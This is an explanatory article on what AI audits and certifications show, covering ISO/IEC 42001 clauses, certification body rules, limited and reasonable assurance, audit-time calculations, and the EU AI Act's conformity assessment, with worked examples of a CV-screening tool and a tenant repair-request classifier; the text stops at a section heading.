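# What AI Audits and Certifications Can and Cannot Show

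## Audits, certificates and accreditation: who vouches for what

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. A certificate is a third party's written statement that something meets a named standard. Both provide assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim, to people who cannot check it themselves. The AI assurance industry is young, but the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the British market and put their contribution to the economy in 2024 at about £1.01 billion. Third-party firms make up only a small part of that market.

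A company is about to buy a tool for screening CVs, and the vendor produces a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation governs its AI. The buyer wants to know whether the tool is safe and lawful to use, but the certificate does not show either. An auditor examined the vendor's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which the vendor governs its AI, and may never have tested the tool itself. The certificate is still useful, but to understand what it shows, the buyer has to work out who vouched for what, using terms that come partly from technical standards and partly from accountancy.

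### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation is a test or analysis of what an AI system does. For example, an evaluator might run ten thousand old applications through the CV tool and record what share of the women and what share of the men it shortlists. They can do this without deciding beforehand which rates would be acceptable.

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that write most of the standards in this field, define an audit in their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000 (2020), as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to collect. Evaluations often supply evidence for an audit, but a benchmark score with no threshold attached is not an audit finding.

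Not all writers on AI use the words this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it, and reserves "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit, in the paper's usage, can involve both. A buyer who reads "independently evaluated" in a brochure should therefore check whether the evaluation set any criteria that had to be met.

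Certification comes after the audit. Someone reviews the evidence, someone decides whether it shows that the object fulfils the requirements, and only then does anyone issue a statement. ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if an independent third party does. Either way, it records a pass. A vendor that fails an audit gets no certificate, so a buyer who looks only at certificates sees only the successes. ISO/IEC also note that such an assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", and their vocabulary leaves out the concept of compliance.

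### First, second and third parties

The same vocabulary classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object, or is the object, does the work itself. The vendor's bias test of its own CV tool is an example. The test is still first-party if the vendor hires a consultant to run it on its behalf and under its control, so an outside firm's logo on the cover does not show which kind of assessment it was.

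A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object being assessed, such as a buyer running a trial, a consumer organisation, or a regulator enforcing product law to protect the public. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not depend on fees, so a certification body that the vendor chose and paid still counts as a third party.

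### The chain above the certificate

Most buyers can't judge a certification body any better than they can judge the CV tool. The standards system deals with this through layers of organizations, each vouching for the layer below.

The auditee, here the vendor, is at the bottom and claims to meet ISO/IEC 42001. The certification body audits the vendor and, if satisfied, vouches that the vendor's management system meets that standard. The main rules for certification bodies are in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2015), which sets requirements for the competence, consistency and impartiality of bodies that certify management systems of any type. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, supplements these rules for AI, on the grounds that auditors of AI management systems need specialised knowledge.

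An accreditation body then vouches that the certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work. A firm can therefore be accredited to issue information-security certificates but not AI ones. In the EU, a national accreditation body does this job under a 2008 regulation. *Artificial Intelligence – Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (CEN and CENELEC, 2024), a technical report from two of Europe's standards organisations, describes accreditation as "the last level of public control" in the system. Outside that framework, an accreditation body's authority can have a weaker basis. ISO/IEC accept that it may come from government, but also from contracts or simply from market acceptance.

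Accreditation for AI certification is recent in the UK. In September 2025 UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, was carrying out witnessed assessments, in which its assessors watch a certification body's auditors at work, in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, were close to finishing the process for ISO/IEC 42001, and twelve more had applications in progress. Any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that one of the seven had issued by then lacked UKAS accreditation, though another country's accreditation body may already have approved the firm that issued it.

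Accreditation bodies are themselves subject to ISO/IEC 17011, and they check one another against it by peer evaluation. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the worldwide arrangement under which they recognise each other's work. It replaced two organisations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories, ILAC, as the IAF announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). The IAF and ILAC marks remain valid during the changeover, which should last until at least January 2029, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a notice from the American accreditation body ANAB.

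Each step up this chain gives the buyer more reason to trust the people one step down, but no step tests the CV tool. The peer evaluators examine how UKAS works, UKAS assessors examine how auditors audit, and the auditors examine the vendor's management system. Only the auditors visit the vendor, apart from an assessor who occasionally watches them work. The upper layers are also optional. The ISO/IEC definition of certification doesn't require the certifier to be accredited, so an unaccredited firm can issue a document that looks much the same.

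### Four kinds of object

ISO/IEC call the thing being assessed the object. It can be almost anything that can have requirements, such as a product, a service, a design, a set of data, a person or an organisation. Different objects fall under different rulebooks, so the rulebook's number is often the quickest way to tell what a certificate covers. A vendor's sales folder for the CV tool could refer to four of these rulebooks.

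| Object | Rules for the assessing body | What a good result would mean for the CV tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | The vendor governs its AI in the way ISO/IEC 42001 requires | How the tool treats applicants |
| Product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 | The tool meets the requirements of a named product scheme | How the vendor manages its other systems |
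| Person | ISO/IEC 17024 | The individual who tested the tool has shown a defined level of competence | Whether that individual did this job well |
| Claim | ISO/IEC 17029 | A particular sentence about the tool is true, or plausible | Everything outside the sentence |

Claims need the most care. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Guidelines for validation and verification programmes* (2024) singles out ISO/IEC 17029 as the standard under which the object of assessment has to be a claim. Under it, a body can verify that a claim about the past is truthful ("in 2025 the tool shortlisted men and women at rates within three points of each other") or validate that a claim about future use is plausible ("it will do so for your applicants"). A vendor may prefer to use a verified claim about the past to advertise a claim about future use. ISO/IEC (2019) also allows bodies working to this standard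 to be first, second or third parties, so a reference to ISO/IEC 17029 does not show that anyone independent was involved.

Certificates for people are about to matter more. A new standard for the bodies that issue them, ISO/IEC 17024:2026, came out on 1 April 2026, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*. In Britain, an AI Assurance Consortium launched in June 2026 with a first-year programme that includes a code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance practitioners. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls these the building blocks of a future certification scheme, so British buyers cannot yet ask for an auditor certified under it. The government's roadmap had also looked at certifying the processes that an assurance firm uses, such as its method for a bias audit. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines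 three quality assurance models*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that the first approach vouches for professionals and the second for their procedures. Neither approach vouches for the system that the professional goes on to examine.

A certificate for one kind of object is therefore not direct evidence about another. It can be indirect evidence, and there is a reasonable argument for certifying organisations even when the buyer cares about the product. CEN and CENELEC report that, in practice, under the EU's former medical-device rules, notified bodies (the organisations that EU member states designate to carry out assessments required by EU law) expected makers of device software to have their full quality-assurance system assessed. They expected this because software cannot be tested exhaustively and checks on the finished product alone gave too little assurance.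 Similarly, a vendor that investigates complaints and keeps records of its tests will probably ship fewer bad CV tools than one that does neither. Yet the same report, working from the early-2024 text of the EU AI Act, identifies ISO/IEC 17065, the product standard, as the preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. Evidence about the process makes a product assessment more believable but does not replace it.

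### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can examine the same object against the same criteria and provide very different degrees of confidence. Accountants mark this difference with two established levels of assurance. These are set out in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for reports on something other than past financial figures.

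For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, though this is not a guarantee. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, in words such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects," with the relevant law or standard. The words "in all material respects" allow for errors that the auditor judged too small to matter.

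For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk of being wrong and does less work. In the IAASB's examples, the auditor may examine fewer items, rely more on asking staff and looking for odd patterns in the figures, and do little or no testing of whether controls operate. The auditor words the conclusion negatively, writing that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a failure to comply.

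The two sentences sound alike to a hurried reader. The negative one is only as reliable as the search behind it, and its wording would allow an auditor who had asked three managers whether the CV tool was fair to sign it honestly. To guard against this, the IAASB requires the work to yield a meaningful level of assurance, which it defines as raising users' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". The report must also state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. The first threshold is low, so the summary of procedures matters more in a limited-assurance report than in a reasonable-assurance one.

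An auditor who could not get enough evidence, or who found a material error, must modify the conclusion. A qualified conclusion, marked by the words "except for", means that the problem is material but not pervasive. An adverse conclusion means that the statement under examination is wrong in a pervasive way, and a disclaimer means that the auditor declines to reach a conclusion. Under the IAASB's rules, consulting work and "agreed-upon procedures", where an accountant carries out a list of checks, are not assurance engagements. The board also warns that a phrase such as "performed by reference to ISAE 3000" may mislead, because an auditor can use it without claiming to have followed the standard.

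Certificates for management systems do not normally carry either label; a vendor either has the certificate or does not. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading AI developers.

### The form of an audit conclusion

Each of these documents records that an auditor, using specific methods and access, found that an object met specific criteria at a specific time. The IAASB requires an assurance report to include most of these details. Its list includes the subject matter, the criteria, a summary of the work, a statement about independence and the date. The auditor has no duty to carry out further procedures after that date. This matters especially for AI because, according to Brundage and colleagues, systems change so often that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

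For the CV tool, the completed sentence might run as follows. A certification body that the vendor hired interviewed staff and sampled records over four days, and found in March that the management system at the vendor's head office met ISO/IEC 42001. Put like that, the distance to "the tool is safe and lawful" is plain, and the buyer can see which blank to press the vendor on. Six things bound any such conclusion:

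1. Standard: the criteria that the auditor applied, and whether they bear on safety or on law.
2. Scope: the organisation, systems and risks that the auditor covered.
3. Access: what the auditor was able to see.
4. Methods: how the auditor tested and sampled, and what a clean result can rule out.
5. Independence: who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could end the contract.
6. Date: when the auditor looked, and what has changed since.

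## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation conducts itself, but no minimum score that an AI system has to reach. A certificate attests that the vendor of the CV tool makes its decisions about AI in the way the standard requires, but most of those decisions are still the vendor's own. ISO and IEC published the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, in December 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' 2024 edition is identical, and the European standards body CEN adopted the standard without modification in March 2026.

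ISO/IEC 42001 states that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" in its dealings with AI, and that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes". Firms that sell certification claim more. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, advertises "independent assurance that your AI systems are governed responsibly across their lifecycle". What "responsibly" can mean here depends on how much the standard leaves for the organisation to decide.

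### Clauses 4 to 10

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their numbers and titles with ISO's other management-system standards, such as those for quality and information security. Each clause requires the organization to do some things and lets it decide others.

| Clause | What the organisation has to do | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Work out its role, the purpose of its AI systems and what interested parties require | Which of those requirements to address, and where the management system's boundary runs |
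| 5 Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Most of the policy's content |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts, set objectives | Which risks are acceptable, which methods to use, which controls to apply |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | What competence each job needs |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the plans made under clause 6 and repeat the assessments | How often, and which changes count as significant |
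| 9 Performance evaluation | Monitor, run internal audits, hold management reviews | What to measure, how and when |
| 10 Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | Which corrective action fits |

Clause 4.2 requires the vendor to identify the people with a stake in its AI, find out what they require, and decide which of these requirements its management system will address. If job applicants want reasons for a rejection, the vendor can record that request and leave it outside the system. The vendor can't treat its legal duties as optional in the same way, because clause 5.2 requires its AI policy to include a commitment to meet "applicable requirements".

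### Risk criteria and the risk assessment

The organisation's most consequential choice is its AI risk criteria, which it sets for itself under clause 6.1.1 to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard does not classify any particular risk as either.

In the risk assessment under clause 6.1.2, the organisation identifies risks that help or hinder the AI objectives it has set. It analyses each risk's potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood "where applicable", and determines a level of risk. It then compares the results with its own criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. Under clause 6.1.3, it chooses how to treat them, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

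Suppose the CV tool shortlists men at a rate four percentage points above the rate for women. The vendor's risk criteria accept a gap of up to five points, while a competitor with an equally biased tool accepts only one. An auditor who applied the standard correctly could pass the vendor and cite the competitor for breaking its own rule by releasing the tool.

The clause constrains the assessment method. A vendor that considered only its own legal exposure would fail, because the analysis has to cover individuals and societies. A vendor whose assessors reached a different answer each time would also fail, because repeated assessments have to be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". But a careful assessment with a lax threshold can meet all of these requirements.

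### The AI system impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires a second assessment, in which the organisation determines what the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of an AI system could do to individuals, groups and societies. It must take account of the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved, document the result, and consider that result in the risk assessment. Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to repeat the exercise at planned intervals, or when someone proposes a significant change.

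For the CV tool, a serious impact assessment would cover applicants with gaps in their employment, applicants with foreign qualifications, and the chance that an employer will use the ranking as the final decision. But the organisation defines the process, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the standard "less prescriptive" about how to carry out this assessment. ISO has since issued more detailed guidance, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025), on when to assess and what to write down. A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without having followed this guidance.

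A bad result does not prevent a release either. The vendor has to consider the findings, but management may still accept the remaining risk under clause 6.1.3. The vendor also does not have to publish the results, though it can share them "where appropriate" with interested parties that it has itself defined.

### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, covering policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for outsiders, use, and relationships with suppliers and customers. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. Examples include keeping event logs while an AI system is in use (A.6.2.8) and recording where its training data came from (A.7.5). Most of the 38 require the organisation to define, document or establish something.

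Annex A is a reference list, and it states that organisations need not use every control in it and can design their own. Under clause 6.1.3, the organisation first works out which controls its risk treatment needs, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. It lists the necessary controls in the Statement of Applicability and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. It may exclude a control because the risk assessment did not show a need for it, so lenient risk criteria can shorten the final list.

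A buyer can get more out of this document by knowing which duties appear in the main clauses and which appear only in the annex. The AI policy, the assignment of responsibilities and the impact assessment appear in both, so a vendor that excluded the corresponding controls would still owe them under clauses 5 and 6. By contrast, the following are specific controls in Annex A with no equivalent in the main clauses:

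- testing the AI system before release (A.6.2.4)
- monitoring it in operation (A.6.2.6)
- keeping event logs (A.6.2.8)
- meeting data-quality requirements (A.7.4)
- planning how to tell users about incidents (A.8.4)

A company that trains its own model would struggle to justify excluding tests, and a competent auditor should object if it tried. A company that only uses someone else's system might have a good reason to exclude them. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have quite different safeguards, and the certificate alone does not show the difference. The Statement of Applicability shows it, but the vendor only has to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", so a buyer may have to make access to the statement a condition of the purchase.

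Even where the vendor includes the testing control, it chooses the pass mark. Annex B, which offers guidance on each control, suggests that organisations document "acceptable error rates" and gives the F1 score as an example of a performance measure. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag, with recall R, the share of true cases that it caught:

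F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Under the guidance in Annex B, an organisation can decide that F1 suits its purpose and set the value it expects the system to meet. The annex gives no value, only advice to consider expert recommendations and the performance of existing non-AI practices. Organisations may depart from the guidance without justifying the departure in the Statement of Applicability.

The standard sets no thresholds because it applies to organisations of any size and in any sector that provide or use AI, and no single error rate could suit a film recommender, a CV tool and a self-driving car. Thresholds have to come from elsewhere, such as a product standard, a regulator or the buyer's contract.

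### The two-stage audit

Certification bodies audit against these requirements under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB, the Indian accreditation board, sets out clauses from both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, the form its assessors use to check certification bodies applying to work in this field.

In stage 1, the auditors collect the documentation that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, study how the vendor has designed its management system, and assess whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists what an organisation typically keeps: an AI policy, a scope document, a risk assessment and treatment plan with the Statement of Applicability, impact assessments, competence records, monitoring records and event logs. The auditors write a report identifying any concerns that could become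 nonconformities at stage 2, and give the vendor time to resolve them. A weakness that the vendor fixes before stage 2 may never become a formal finding.

In Stage 2, the auditors evaluate whether the vendor has put the management system into practice effectively, and confirm that the vendor "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They must at least interview staff, observe work, and review documents and records, but the audit rules do not require anyone to run the AI system.

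Suppose the vendor updated its CV model forty times in the past year. An auditor might pick five updates and ask for the test report on each. They would check that the vendor ran the tests its procedure requires, that the results met its release criteria, and that the right manager approved the release. If all five updates passed these checks, the auditor would have evidence that the release process works. They would not have repeated any of the tests, and would have no direct evidence about the other thirty-five updates.

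The rules require auditors to tell the vendor at the closing meeting that they worked from a sample, which introduces uncertainty, and to include a disclaimer saying so in their written report. But the report goes to the vendor, and the certificate does not have to include the disclaimer, so the buyer, who needs the warning more, may never see it.

### Nonconformities and the decision to certify

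When auditors find that a vendor has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity against that requirement and set out the evidence. They may not suggest the cause of the nonconformity or a solution, because they would then be acting as consultants to a client they are judging. The vendor has to analyse the cause and propose a solution.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it does not. A vendor that had never carried out an impact assessment would probably receive a major nonconformity, while a single missing training record among many would be a minor one.

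The grade of a nonconformity determines what must happen before certification. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must review, accept and verify the vendor's correction and its corrective action (the step that removes the cause). If it cannot verify them within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to review and accept the vendor's plan, so a vendor can receive a valid certificate while its minor nonconformities are still open. Where verification is required, the certification body may do it by reading documents that the vendor sends in, with a further visit only where necessary.

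Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides on certification, based on the audit report, the handling of nonconformities and the auditors' recommendation. That person's knowledge can be less specialized than the auditors', as long as another employee with the full technical competence has reviewed the report. Shorter surveillance audits then follow within a three-year cycle.

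### Who the auditors are

ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves each certification body to work out what its auditors need to know. For AI, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), the formal title of ISO/IEC 42006, adds minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years of full-time experience in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of work connected with AI
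- 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems and audit management
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full management-system audits, within the past five years

The team as a whole must also know every control in Annex A, the legal obligations that apply to AI, and methods such as machine learning. Another requirement, close to the buyer's concern, is that the team can trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system involved.

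These qualifications are reasonable for someone who examines how a company governs AI, but they don't show that the person can test AI systems. Someone with one year of AI-related work could meet them without ever having measured a model for bias. Auditors' experience with AI audits is also limited because the field is new. An audit team leader normally qualifies through supervised work on three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027, three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, can count instead.

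### An audit-time calculation

How closely auditors can look depends on how long they have. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets binding rules for audit time, and Annex B works through examples. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the American audit firm Sensiba, gives figures that the firm attributes to the standard. The calculation starts with the number of people whose work involves the AI management system, including contractors, converted into full-time equivalents. It then takes into account the organisation's role.

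Suppose the CV vendor has 30 such people. If it only develops or provides AI, the figure is 6 auditor-days. If it is an AI producer, responsible for the whole life cycle from design to deployment, the figure is 8.5. If it has several roles, for example because it also uses AI from other companies, the figure is 11.5, nearly twice that for a vendor that only develops or provides AI.

At the highest figure, 11.5 auditor-days, three auditors working separately would finish in just under four days. They would have to work separately because two auditors who spend a whole day together with the same auditee normally count as one auditor-day, according to European Accreditation's *Question 50.3 ISO/IEC 17021-1 cl. 9.1.4* (2025). At eight hours a day, 11.5 auditor-days is 92 hours. Spread evenly over seven clauses and 38 controls, that is about two hours for each, including the time the auditors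 need to consult one another and write the report.

The certification body then adjusts the base figure. NSAI applies percentage modifiers for factors such as regulated sectors, complex AI systems, sensitive or high-risk uses and third-party arrangements. If these added 20 per cent for the CV vendor, the audit would take 13.8 auditor-days. But the base figure depends on people and roles, not models, so two vendors with 30 staff start from the same figure even if one has a single model and the other has fifty. Any extra audit time for the additional models has to come from the complexity modifier.

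### The wording of the certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires most of the information on the certificate: the client's name and location, the dates of issue and expiry, an identification code, the standard and its edition, the certification body's details, and a scope statement covering the activities, products and services at each site. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a signature and two other items, and its Annex C provides a template.

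The first item is the version of the Statement of Applicability that the certification is based on. A buyer can use it to check that the copy the vendor sends is the one the auditors examined. The second is a notice that the certificate "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The general rules also forbid the vendor to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or to imply that the certification body has certified a product. If the vendor's web page for the CV tool is headed "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", the vendor is breaking the terms of its certificate, and the certification body has to act.

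### A conforming company with a dangerous system

A company can conform honestly to ISO/IEC 42001 and still have a system that is far from safe. For example, a company might sell landlords a tool that reads tenants' repair requests and flags any that describe an immediate danger, such as a gas leak. Staff handle the flagged requests within an hour and the rest within a week.

The company tests the tool on 10,000 old messages, of which 1,000 describe a danger. The tool flags 1,000 messages and is right about 850 of them. Precision and recall are both 0.85, so the F1 score is 0.85 as well, comfortably above the company's release criterion of 0.80. The average conceals a difference between tenants, however:

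| Tenants who reported a danger | Dangerous messages | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language | 900 | 820 | 80 | 91% |
| Writing in a second language | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% |

The company follows the standard throughout. It defines the tool's purpose and its own role (clause 4), and adopts a policy and names an owner (clause 5). Its impact assessment records that the tool works badly for people writing in a second language. In its risk assessment, the company rates the problem as moderate because these people write a tenth of the messages. A moderate risk is acceptable under its criteria, and a director accepts it in writing (clause 6). Staff have the right training (clause 7). The company tests the tool against the documented criterion, releases it and repeats its assessments every year (clause 8). It tracks the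 overall F1 score each month, and its internal auditors and senior managers review the results (clause 9). When the internal auditors find an incomplete record, the company corrects it and removes the cause (clause 10). The certification auditors sample the files, find them in order and recommend certification.

A new landlord then buys the tool for an estate where half of the messages reporting danger come from tenants writing in a second language. Expected recall falls to about 61%, the average of 30% and 91%. About 39 of every hundred of these messages go into next week's queue.

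An exacting auditor could argue that a new estate with different tenants called for a fresh impact assessment, since clause 6.1.4 requires the assessment to take account of the setting in which the organisation deploys the system. ISO/IEC 42006 also makes it an audit objective to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls. But that judgement is to be "based on the risk assessment", which in this case rated the problem as acceptable. And if the company did reassess, it could record the lower figure, have the director accept the risk again and remain in conformity, because the standard contains no number that the auditor could use to overrule them.

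Clause 10 is of limited help because a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. The company's own criterion tolerates some missed messages, so a single missed gas leak need not be a nonconformity. The company would be more likely to learn of the danger through the channel for reporting adverse impacts in control A.8.3, provided that it had included that control and someone at the estate used it.

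### What certification contributes

The same example also shows how certification can help. When the reports of missed gas leaks arrive, the landlord can find a named person responsible for the tool. The company's files contain the test results, the impact assessment that identified the weakness and the signature of the director who accepted it. An uncertified competitor might have none of these, and might not know that its tool had the weakness. A recorded decision is much more useful to investigators, insurers and courts than an undocumented oversight.

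Several of the standard's requirements would improve many organisations that use AI. To meet the resource controls, a company in effect compiles an inventory of the data, tools, computing systems and people behind each AI system. For the impact assessment, it has to record who could be hurt, including through foreseeable misuse. Control A.3.3 calls for a process for reporting concerns, and the guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting and protection from reprisals. Under clause 10.2, a company that finds a nonconformity has to determine its cause and check for similar ones elsewhere. If the CV vendor found a faulty test on one model, for example, it would have to check the tests on its other models.

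An outside audit makes these practices more credible than a vendor's own description of them. A major nonconformity blocks the certificate until the vendor deals with it, and persistent or serious failure leads to suspension. Auditors are also meant to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the vendor has achieved the objectives it set, so written policies that nobody reads should not be enough to pass. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows bodies that certify AI products under ISO/IEC 17065 to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work, though the certificate is only one input to a product assessment with its own requirements.

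The requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 cannot establish whether certified organisations go on to deploy fewer harmful systems, which is an empirical question. Until the vendor offers evidence of results, the buyer of the CV tool can treat the certificate as a reason to expect that certain records exist, and ask for them: the Statement of Applicability, the impact assessment for the tool, the risk criteria, and the latest test results with the pass mark the vendor chose.

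## Why a certificate does not settle whether a system is lawful

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification auditors to determine whether a client's management system can ensure that the client meets its legal requirements. But a note to the same clause states that such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The certificate therefore doesn't show the buyer of the CV tool whether the tool itself meets the requirements that the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets for it.

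### What the AI Act requires of a CV tool

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of an outright ban, on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications. A company can argue that its system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. Ranking applicants by their CVs is profiling. Under the Act, the vendor is the tool's provider and the employer who uses it is the deployer.

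These duties do not bind the vendor yet. They were due to apply to tools of this kind from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them. Lawmakers' stated reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A vendor that advertises an "AI Act compliant" CV tool in December 2026 is therefore mostly describing its preparations.

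Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of webinar slides from the certification body BSI, matches most of these articles to draft European standards, which appear in the last column.

| Article | What the vendor has to show about the tool | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | It has identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and tested against thresholds set in advance | prEN 18228 |
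| 10 Data | The data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and the vendor has examined them for bias | prEN 18284 |
| 11 Documentation | A technical file, complete before sale and up to date since, demonstrates compliance | None listed |
| 12 Records | The tool logs events automatically | prEN 18229-1 |
| 13 Transparency | The instructions tell employers what the tool can do, how accurate it is and where it fails | prEN 18229-1 |
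| 14 Human oversight | A person can understand, override and stop the tool | prEN 18229-1 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | The tool performs at an appropriate level throughout its life | prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18282 |

Article 17 also requires the vendor to have a quality management system that covers thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the Act, test procedures, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The vendor has to meet this requirement as well as those that apply to the tool itself. If it trained the tool on unrepresentative CVs, it has breached Article 10 however good its procedures are.

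The EU AI Act has no numerical pass mark. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor first decides what level is appropriate. But a national market surveillance authority can examine the system, disagree and order the vendor to fix or withdraw it. Under Article 82, the authority can act even against a system that complies with the Act if it still puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

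### When the vendor can assess itself

The Act does not require an outside body to check CV tools before they go on sale, even though they are high-risk systems. Under Article 43, the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements, depends on the type of system.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Who carries out the assessment | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
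| Annex III, except biometrics | CV screening, credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, biometrics | Remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws | Software in a medical device | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

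When the CV vendor assesses itself, it verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical file against the system requirements, and checks that it designed the tool as the file describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. This is a first-party assessment, so the CE mark on a CV tool does not show that anyone outside the company has examined it. Certification bodies sometimes suggest otherwise. BSI, for example, states on a slide advertising its testing service that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment.

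Notified bodies do more than the auditors of a management system. For a biometric system, the notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical file. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. A certificate from this procedure is direct evidence about a particular system, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### How presumption of conformity works

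Words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" give engineers little to work with. EU product law fills the gap with harmonised standards, and rewards companies that follow them with a presumption of conformity. The presumption comes about in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards that support a law. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and its list covers ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity.
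2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts each standard. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the text.
3. CEN and CENELEC approve and publish the standard.
4. The Commission assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities then have to presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this puts the burden on public authorities "to disprove conformity".

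Suppose an authority runs its own test on a CV tool whose vendor followed every relevant standard, and finds that the tool marks down applicants who took parental leave. The authority can use that result to rebut the presumption that the tool complies with the law. Until someone runs such a test, the presumption stands. A vendor can also lawfully show compliance without following the standards, but this is usually harder.

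The presumption depends on following the standard, and the vendor can claim it without a certificate. A certificate is evidence that the vendor follows the standard, but an authority may not find it convincing.

These standards have legal effects, so it matters who writes them and how openly. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, has asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. CEN and CENELEC also missed both the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and the extended deadline of August 2025.

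### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not give the presumption

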